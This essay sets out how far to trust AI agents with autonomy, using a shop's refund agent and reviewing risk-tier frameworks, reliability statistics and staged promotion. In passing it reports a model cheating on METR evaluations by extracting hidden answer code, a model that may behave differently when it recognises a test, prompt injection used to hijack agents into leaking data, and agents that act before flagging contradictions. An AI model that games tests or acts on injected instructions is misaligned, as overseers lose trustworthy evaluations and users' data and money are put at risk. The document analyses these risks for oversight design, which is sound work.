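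The danger comes from letting an agent both read private data and send data out. Waghmare and Sufi built a rule that treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, some of which included prompt injections (planted instructions meant to hijack the agent). They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that paused only actions that change something would have paused 18.

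In 1,209 ordinary runs, the simpler rule produced 1,895 approval requests, and the new rule would have added just nine. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because a web address can carry data. The exercise counted pauses in old recordings, so it can't show how many leaks the rule would have prevented.

Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, which needs rounds of feedback from the person who wants it. Subjectivity makes a result hard to check, but doesn't by itself make a mistake serious. An agent can write ten versions of an apology to a customer at almost no risk as long as an employee picks the one to send. Developers sometimes measure success with a number instead, such as the share of visitors who buy after reading a page. The result is then easy to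 check, but an agent could reach the target by writing a page that promises too much, and the shop would later lose money on returns.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds two properties from its focus on security. One is whether an opponent can influence what the agent reads, as any dishonest customer can when an agent handles refunds. The other is urgency. If a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it, approval isn't a realistic safeguard, and the remaining options are to let the agent act within preset limits or not to automate the decision.

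### Two questions, and where they are not enough

A long list of properties is awkward to use many times a day. PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?* reduces it to two questions, whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. PostHog makes software for product developers, and its examples come from its own code.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
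| **Easy to check** | Level 3: the agent works by itself, for example on routine updates to software components | Level 2: the agent does the work, but a safety check controls the last step |
| **Hard to check** | Level 1: a person reviews drafts, for example changes meant to make code more readable | Level 0: the agent only assists |

The grid is easy to remember and works well for most programming, where a draft affects nobody until someone accepts it. It works less well for tasks that are easy to check but impossible to undo. PostHog places these at level 2 and recommends automating more of the final safety checks so that people don't become the bottleneck. Waghmare and Sufi would never let an agent take an irreversible action alone. *HAIF* falls between them, allowing up to its fourth tier for well-defined, easily checked work with a mature record, but only its second if an error would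 have serious legal, financial or safety consequences.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask when the check happens. A reversible action can be checked the next morning, but a check on an irreversible one can prevent harm only if it finishes before the agent acts. Before refunding $2,000 for a returned camera, the shop can confirm the order and the amount within a second, but someone has to open the box to see whether the camera is inside. Opening the box is easy, but if the agent pays when the courier scans the parcel, that check happens after the money has gone.

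The severity of a possible mistake also matters. Every email to a customer is irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in their strictest class. If the shop followed that policy literally, an employee would have to approve every note saying "we have received your photograph", which would be absurd because sending one by mistake harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity.

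The grid also fails for actions that are safe one at a time but harmful in bulk. PostHog says in a footnote that scale isn't a factor, because setting autonomy correctly for each task also prevents problems at scale. This is a fair reply to the people it mainly addresses, who confuse autonomy with running many agents at once, but it assumes that many actions together do no more harm than the sum of small, separate mistakes.

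Suppose 900 of the shop's monthly requests are for $40 each. If the agent wrongly pays one in twenty, the shop loses $1,800 a month, which is less than the price of one camera. But if the agent misreads a rule the same way every time, or customers share wording that always works, it could wrongly pay all 900. The shop would lose $36,000, even though each payment was well under the $100 ceiling and looked normal by itself. Recovering the money would also be harder, because the shop would have to ask 900 customers to return $40 each.

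This has happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's office run by a version of its model Claude. Employees talked it into selling products, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time. Current models are much more capable, but customers still have the same incentive to try. IMDA lists speed and volume as separate risks because agents can act faster than people can notice a problem. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which someone splits a harmful project into pieces that look innocent until they are combined. The total effect of repeated actions should therefore count as a property of the task, and the shop needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each one.

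### What the agent can do sets only the upper limit

PostHog also argues that the right level of autonomy does not depend on the model, but this goes too far. A weak agent should not get a task merely because the task is easy to check and undo, since people would spend their time rejecting its work. The advice is still useful for anyone tempted to remove safeguards whenever a better model appears.

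*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, gives capability a more limited role, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows it to do.

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the company allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a result when called | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people do everything else |
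| 3 | Plan and use tools for a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way back or another way to limit the harm |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, reversibility, safeguards and who would answer for a failure. If it isn't, they choose a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. By contrast, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can reliably complete,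 which Zheng and colleagues would call its capability.

ExxonMobil applied the procedure to a group of agents that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks the group to "find and fix data gaps", one agent locates them, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each agent alone is at C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents turn a goal into a plan and carry it out.

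The company nevertheless holds the system at A3, where a supervisor monitors it and approves consequential actions. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste computing power. Zheng and colleagues didn't restrict the system further because people can check its results against the original data, each agent takes only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. But reversing a repair won't correct what another system has already done with the bad data, so the supervisor has to notice the mistake quickly.

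A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers work through roughly 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has C3 capability, but the company allows it only to give advice. There is no definitive answer to check its conclusions against, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well. The two systems differ in capability, but the gap between A3 and A2 exists mainly because the second system's conclusions are harder to check and its mistakes are harder to undo.

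### Acting alone, proposing, and never acting

ExxonMobil assigns one level to a whole system, while Arora and colleagues divide a system's individual actions into three tiers. The agent may take actions in the autonomous tier without review. It may propose actions in the advisory tier but needs a person's approval to take them. It may never take actions in the prohibited tier, whatever instructions it receives.

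In the hospital example, the agents may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists on their own. They may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. They may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.

The tiers are part of the Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that a team writes once it has justified the agent. It also states the goal and when to stop, what the agent may remember, when it must hand over to a person, how the team will test and monitor it, and what happens when the model changes. The hospital agents must stop if chart data are missing for two hours, and they delete their working memory of a patient when the episode of care ends. After a model upgrade, the team has to test again that the agents respect the boundaries between tiers, because a more accurate model could still be worse at staying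 within them.

According to an IMDA case study, Dayos, a software company in Singapore, uses similar tiers for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

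Dayos describes the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful. A password reset for an impostor can be reversed in seconds, but the impostor may already have read private files, and an audit two weeks later would come too late. Waghmare and Sufi place changes to access and credentials in their "hard to recover" class for a similar reason. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system, but the case study gives no error rate.

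None of these schemes has been tested in a trial comparing organisations that use it with organisations that don't. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation to future work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is openly conceptual, and Waghmare and Sufi say they have no evidence that their classes reduce harm in real use. The case for the schemes rests on reasoning and selected examples. Reversibility and checking matter in all of them, and the reasoning for this is strong, but there is little basis for preferring one scheme's exact levels to another's.

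### Sorting the refund agent's actions

Three tiers are enough for the refund desk because the agent's task already limits it to one order at a time and to refunds of up to $100.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order and this customer's messages | Act alone | Nothing changes, and the agent sees only the data it needs |
| Ask the customer for a photograph | Act alone | Nobody can unsend the message, but a mistake does almost no harm |
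| Pay a refund of up to $100 that clearly fits the rules | Act alone | The money is hard to recover, but the loss is small and has a maximum |
| Pay $2,000 for a camera | Propose only | The loss is large, and the decisive check may come after payment |
| Choose which of two people to refund for a gift | Propose only | The amount may be small, but the rules don't say what the shop wants |
| Order a replacement | Propose only | The warehouse may ship it before anyone corrects the record |
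| Refuse a claim because the photograph looks false | Propose only | The agent could wrongly accuse an honest customer, and the evidence is hard to check |
| Send a refund to an account that didn't pay for the order | Never | Fraudsters would want exactly this, and the ordinary task doesn't need it |
| Export customers' addresses | Never | Nobody can undo a leak, and no refund requires the export |
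| Change the refund rules or the agent's own ceiling | Never | The agent would be setting the limits of its own authority |

Refunds of up to $100 are the least certain entry. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, each one would need approval because only the customer can return the money. The shop can still reasonably let the agent pay if it has decided in advance that it can afford an occasional $40 mistake. But it must also cap the total, because small refunds can add up, as with the 900 identical claims. The shop should build both the refund ceiling and the "never" tier into the software as well as the agent's instructions. Other tasks may belong in that tier for moral or legal reasons, even when an agent could do them safely.

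The shop can also change a task's properties. When a PostHog engineer used an agent to rewrite a component that every customer query passes through, the company first ran the new version alongside the old one and then switched over in stages, so that mistakes would show up before they did much damage. The shop could do something similar by holding the day's small refunds until the evening and sending them together, though customers would wait a few hours longer for their $40. Until the refunds went out, an employee could cancel any of them, because no money would have left the shop. A sudden run of near-identical claims would also be much easier to spot in one list than in hundreds of separate conversations.

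## How reliable must an agent be before it works alone?

The refund desk's tiers let the agent pay small refunds alone, which makes sense only if it nearly always gets them right. A high success rate on single steps is weak evidence that it does. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, mistakes on different steps are independent, and nobody corrects them. Its chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is then pⁿ.

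| Success on each step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98% |

The cracked kettle case took three tool calls, so an agent that gets each call right 99% of the time would handle it well. A long dispute might take 50 calls. To get all 50 right in 99% of such disputes, the agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 calls.

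Real agents can do better than this formula predicts because they can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. A failed test shows a coding agent that it needs to try again. The shop's ledger also exposes an error when it rejects a refund larger than the payment.

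An agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice. If it opens the wrong customer order at the second step, it may carry out every later step correctly on that order. Asking the model to check its own work may not help, because it can misread a refund rule the same way twice.

Failures also cluster by task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third. A team therefore learns more from finding out which kinds of task its agent fails than from the agent's average success rate.

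### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, which is usually several times less than the human time.

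METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. At METR's standard 50% rate, the latest horizon is about a work week. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of that length, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

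METR reports horizons for success rates of up to 80%, and the horizons at 80% are much shorter than those at 50%. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80%, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. If the newest models have the same ratio, 40 hours at 50% corresponds to about seven hours at 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a higher estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% for the leading models on September 1, extrapolated from a general index of model ability.

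METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve, which relates task length to the odds of success, gives a rough estimate. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. For GPT-5, quadrupling the odds meant making the task about 5.5 times shorter. At that rate, going from 1 to 1 to 99 to 1 would mean making it about 280 times shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would become a 99% horizon of about half a minute, and by the same ratio, a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week would become less than ten minutes.

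These figures come from a fitted curve, and the true ones could be quite different. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

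The 50% figure is still useful to someone who checks the results, because they can keep the successes and discard the failures. When an agent works unattended, the failures reach customers too. The shop should therefore ask how long a task can be before its agent's success rate falls below what the shop needs, which for refunds is far above 80%.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of an employee who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated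 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Cheating can also inflate a model's measured time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### Agents on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at the work that the company's researchers delegate to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, as agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

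At 80% success, OpenAI's in-house horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9. These figures follow from Naam's calculation that the extrapolated 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, an agent that finishes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks may be dependable only for much shorter ones.

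Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather background and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch later tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the employee standard.

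An agent that scores 65% on Epoch's scoring scheme can't necessarily do 65% of the jobs alone, because an article that meets two thirds of the requirements still needs somebody to finish it. The test is small and covers only one organisation, but it checks whether the work is good enough to use, which is what a manager wants to know.

Another benchmark, ORGWorld, tests 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays, in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If failures were spread evenly over the day, the best result would correspond to about 96% success in each hour. If days were also independent, the same agent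 would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time.

### The hardest task an agent can reliably finish

A team can turn results like these into a limit on the size of tasks it delegates. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* offers a method for this. It first breaks a record of an agent's work into meaningful steps, such as "adjust title fonts" instead of every click involved. The number of steps is the task's complexity. The team then chooses a success rate H and finds the highest complexity k at which the agent still reaches it:

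autonomy = max {k : success rate at complexity k ≥ H}

Despite its name, this limit describes capability. If the team raises H from 50% to 99%, the limit falls or stays the same, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Because the definition uses the highest level that passes, it can miss failures at lower levels. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on six-step tasks but only 60% on three-step ones, its autonomy at H = 80% would still be at least six. This could happen in practice, because the agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks that involved finding information or dealing with other people. A more cautious rule would require the agent to pass every level up to the limit.

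The study analysed existing records of agents' work by field. Agents succeeded much less often as tasks grew more complex, even in software engineering, which gets the most attention from developers. They could handle more complex tasks in design. Outside computing, business and office work, the records included few or no tasks of more than six steps, so they can't show how agents would do on longer tasks in those fields.

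The gaps come from the benchmarks themselves. The study mapped 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks, onto American occupations. Computing and mathematics dominated, though they account for only 7.6% of employment. The study estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could prepare a contract unattended. The agents in these records are now old, so their success rates matter less than the method and the gaps in coverage.

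If a task is too complex for the chosen success rate, the study recommends splitting it into simpler parts. In its example, an agent can't implement a whole machine-learning algorithm at the target success rate of 80%, so the user assigns it one component at a time. Somebody has to check the parts before joining them. If an agent gets each of five parts right 80% of the time and nobody checks them, all five will be right only about 33% of the time.

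### How many clean cases are enough?

Benchmarks can help the shop choose a model, but the shop can learn how often that model will get refunds wrong only by testing it on the shop's own requests. Suppose the agent handles n representative requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For small p, this rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

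If an agent handles n test cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. So 300 clean cases support a claim of "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". After 20 clean cases, the true failure rate could still be about 14%. The 3/n rule applies only when there are no failures, and the bound rises quickly once there are some.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 300 cases | Upper bound after 3,000 cases |
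|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |

The shop can gather the least evidence on the claims where a mistake costs the most. If it gets 900 small requests a month, it can collect 300 cases in ten days and 3,000 in a little over three months. If it gets ten claims a month for $2,000 cameras, collecting 300 would take two and a half years.

The cases must also resemble the ones the agent will handle. A clean record from July may not include the shared gifts that arrive in December. If only 60 of 3,000 clean cases involved gifts, the upper bound on the error rate for gifts is 5%, however low the bound is for all cases together. Customers may also change their behaviour once they learn that software decides their claims, and dishonest ones will repeat any story that works. A hundred copies of the same kettle claim provide much less evidence than a hundred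 different claims.

The value of a clean record also depends on reviewers noticing failures. If they catch only half of the agent's mistakes, the bound on its failure rate doubles, so 300 apparently clean cases support only a rate below 2%. Ordinary testing may also miss misaligned behaviour if the model acts differently when it recognises a test.

Rare, large losses are even harder to rule out. If one request in 10,000 leads the agent to disclose a customer's address, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 cases will contain no such request. The shop can't reasonably wait for enough cases to rule out these disclosures, so it should remove the agent's access to other customers' addresses. It can accept statistical evidence for small refunds because it can afford the remaining mistakes.

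Updating the model also weakens the record, because the 3,000 cases came from the old version. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can weaken it too. The newer model may be better on average but worse at something the shop relies on. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Before switching, the shop can run the new version on saved requests, including every one that previously went wrong. It also needs fresh requests, since developers may have adjusted the agent until it passed the old ones.

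### Giving an agent more autonomy, and taking it back

The shop can gather this evidence in stages that limit what a mistake can cost. The amounts here are only examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Decide each request without any effect, while employees handle the real ones | Where the agent and the employees disagree, and who was right |
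| Proposals only | Prepare refunds that an employee approves or corrects | How often its decisions need correction |
| Small limits | Pay up to $50 per order and $400 a day in total | How it performs when its payments are real |
| Wider limits | Pay up to $100 per order and $1,500 a day in total | Whether its record holds with more requests and larger amounts |

Shadow running is safe, but it doesn't test everything. The agent can't ask a customer for another photograph, and customers can't respond to its decisions, so it may perform well in the shadow stage and then struggle in its first real conversation. With the small limits, ten $40 refunds would use up the day's total, and even a badly mistaken agent couldn't lose more than $400 before an employee looked into it.

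*HAIF* gives explicit rules for moving between tiers of autonomy. At the first tier, the AI assists a person who does the work. At the second, a person reviews all of the AI's output before anyone uses it. At the third, people check a sample afterwards. At the fourth, the AI works within fixed limits while people monitor exceptions and audit periodically. An AI that has never done a type of task counts as unproven at it, however capable it is in general.

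An AI must complete at least three work cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third before it is promoted from each. It must also keep its error rate below the tier's threshold and make no critical errors, and the team must have enough people to do the checking the next tier requires. With two-week cycles, as in the framework's example, an AI would need at least 32 weeks to reach the fourth tier.

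Counting cycles is a poor substitute for counting cases. A team that delegates ten tasks per cycle would have 30 cases after three clean cycles, which is only enough to support the claim that the failure rate is below 10%. The refund desk would have well over 1,000 cases in the same six weeks. It would make more sense to require both a minimum time, so that the record covers different conditions, and a minimum number of cases, based on the failure rate the team can accept.

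For the third tier, *HAIF* suggests checking 20% of the output at first. If the shop handles 900 refunds a month, that means 180 checks a month, and it would need almost 17 months without an error to check 3,000. Sampling is much better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. A 20% sample has a one-in-five chance of catching a single wrong refund, but if the agent makes the same mistake on 20 refunds, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%.

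Demotion is deliberately faster than promotion. It happens immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row with an error rate above the threshold, or when there are too few people to check the work. Any team member can demote the AI without formal approval. This is sensible because success makes people want to delegate more, and they may otherwise explain away the first warning signs.

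Two cycles is still a long time for an agent that pays money. With two-week cycles, the refund agent could exceed its error threshold for four weeks and handle more than 800 requests before the rule applied. The shop should have its payment code stop the agent as soon as it reaches the daily total, or when refunds rise far above their usual level. An employee can then find the cause and decide whether to return the agent to only proposing refunds. After a model update, the new version can start with shadow running even if the old one had reached the wider limits.

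*HAIF*'s cycle counts, sampling rates and error limits are reasoned estimates that nobody has yet tested in the field. Granting autonomy slowly and withdrawing it quickly is easier to defend than the exact numbers, because promoting an agent too late wastes some employees' time, while promoting it too early could cost customers money.

### People make mistakes too

Someone might object that these demands are unfair, because employees also pay bad claims and refuse good ones. If the shop's employees get 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, every month of shadow running leads to more mistakes than letting the agent work alone. Demanding near perfection from the agent would keep the less accurate system in place.

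The objection is right that the shop should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the work. But the shop has to measure the error rates of both, and it can't assume that employees' decisions are correct. During shadow running, a second employee could judge the cases where the agent and the first employee disagreed, without knowing which decision came from the agent. The second employee could also check some of the cases where they agreed, since both can be wrong. To tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one with the usual statistical confidence, the shop would need about 2,300 cases each from the agent and the employees.

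An agent and a group of employees with the same error rate can also cause different losses. Ten employees will probably misunderstand a new refund rule in different ways, and one of them may ask a colleague about it, whereas one agent can apply the same misunderstanding to all 900 requests. An agent that errs less often than the employees could therefore still cause the shop's worst month. If the agent's measured error rate is lower than theirs and the daily total limits its losses on any day to what the shop can afford, the shop has good reason to let it pay small refunds alone, even though some of them will be wrong.

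## When should an agent stop and ask?

The refund agent may pay small claims on its own, but it has to recognise the claims it should pass to an employee. If it asks too rarely, it pays bad claims, and if it asks too often, the employees do the work themselves.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, treats the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing as a calculation of expected value. Its example, LookOut, was a program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below a first threshold, asked the user if it was between the first and a second, and opened the calendar and filled in the details itself if it was above the second. Both thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for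 the user, and users could also set them directly.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The same reasoning applies to any single action by an agent. Let p be the probability that the action is right, B the benefit if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking someone who always answers correctly. The expected values are:

- **Act:** pB − (1 − p)L
- **Ask:** pB − c, because the person allows a right action and stops a wrong one
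- **Do nothing:** 0

The expected values of acting and asking both include pB, because a correct answer preserves the benefit. The choice between them therefore depends only on whether the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is larger than c, and acting is at least as good as asking when p ≥ 1 − c/L. A large benefit is not a reason to skip the question unless the delay does harm, which should be included in c. Asking is at least as good as doing nothing when pB ≥ c.

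Suppose each question costs $2 of an employee's time. If a wrong refund loses $40, the agent should pay without asking only when p is at least 0.95. If a wrong refund loses $2,000, p must be at least 0.999. If settling a valid $40 claim is worth $10 to the shop, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2. Leaving a valid claim unanswered also annoys the customer, and the shop can include that harm in B.

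At the threshold of 0.95, mistakes cost as much as questions. Asking about 900 small claims a month would cost $1,800, and so would wrongly paying one in twenty of them. The shop gets too few camera claims to show that its agent meets the threshold. Asking about all ten a month costs only $20, so the shop should ask about every one.

The rule assumes that the person answers correctly, but reviewers miss many dangerous actions. If an employee catches only half of the wrong refunds, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold for a $40 refund falls to 0.90 even though the agent is no more accurate.

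An agent can also do part of the job. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. The refund agent could likewise prepare a refund without sending it, or ask the customer for another photograph.

### When the numbers are wrong

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning the agent is correct about 95% of the time when it reports 95%. Suppose the refund agent reports 97% for every small claim but is correct on only 80% of them. It would pay all 900 claims without asking and lose $7,200 a month, four times the cost of asking about every one.

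The estimate of the loss L can be wrong too. If the agent would repeat the same mistake on 900 small claims, L is $36,000, not $40. Asking about the first such claim still costs $2, so the agent should skip the question only if p is above 0.9999. Asking about the first case of an unfamiliar kind therefore makes sense even when the amount is small. Nobody can put a credible figure on some losses, such as a leaked home address, so the rule gives no threshold for them.

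### Do agents know when they are unsure?

Recent experiments suggest that agents often greatly overestimate the probability that their work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

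| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely separated good solutions from bad ones. A randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Estimates made partway through the work usually fell as the agent continued, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

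Kaddour and colleagues could almost eliminate GPT's overconfidence by adjusting its estimates to match past results. This corrects the average estimate but can't identify which solutions are wrong. If every estimate is close to 35%, the rule sends every task to a person. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped it separate successes from failures for Claude and Gemini, but with only 100 tasks, the improvement could be due to chance.

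These models are now several generations old, and the tasks were hard for them. A newer agent will fail less often, but the shop still needs to know whether the agent is less confident on the cases it gets wrong.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because accurate confidence in each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps right in 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence in each. It completes 90% of the tasks if both mistakes always fall on the same ones, but only 80% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence in later steps.

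Asking an agent to report its doubts more thoroughly can slightly lower its success rate. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average task success was 28.6% with the method that used the least uncertainty reporting and 27.0% with the one that used the most. Training may work better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to predict at each step whether the whole task would succeed, using the actual outcomes as the correct answers. In several environments, this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of whether it would succeed.

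### Stopping too late, and asking too much

An agent can also fail to stop when the reason to stop is visible to it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing instruction or conflicting records, so that the agent should complete one and decline or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59% of those where they should have stopped.

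In some of these tasks, the problem became visible only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent continued after a tool had given it the decisive information. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The models were no more likely to stop when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Liu and colleagues found that models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping, though newer models may do better.

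Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on how the user's possible answers would affect what the agent should do. If one action is acceptable whatever the user prefers, the agent should take it. For example, the refund agent may not know whether a kettle arrived cracked or dented, but if both qualify for a refund, it has no reason to ask. If every possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all, the agent should ask. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change that makes it possible. The models tested could often recognise when they needed to ask or propose a change, but they also did so when they could simply have acted.

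How often an agent asks depends on the software that runs it as well as on its model. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), agents using the same OpenAI model asked the user in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex software but in 10.5% under OpenCode. The shop should therefore test the complete product, including cases where the agent should ask and similar cases where it should continue.

### Where to put checks in a long task

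Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so the cost of checking late grows with each step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. People usually followed the same sequence:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
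2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a method for scheduling checks. The method uses each step's probability of success to calculate the expected time to confirm, diagnose and redo the steps between each possible pair of consecutive checks. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total time. After a successful check, the user doesn't have to search the earlier steps for mistakes.

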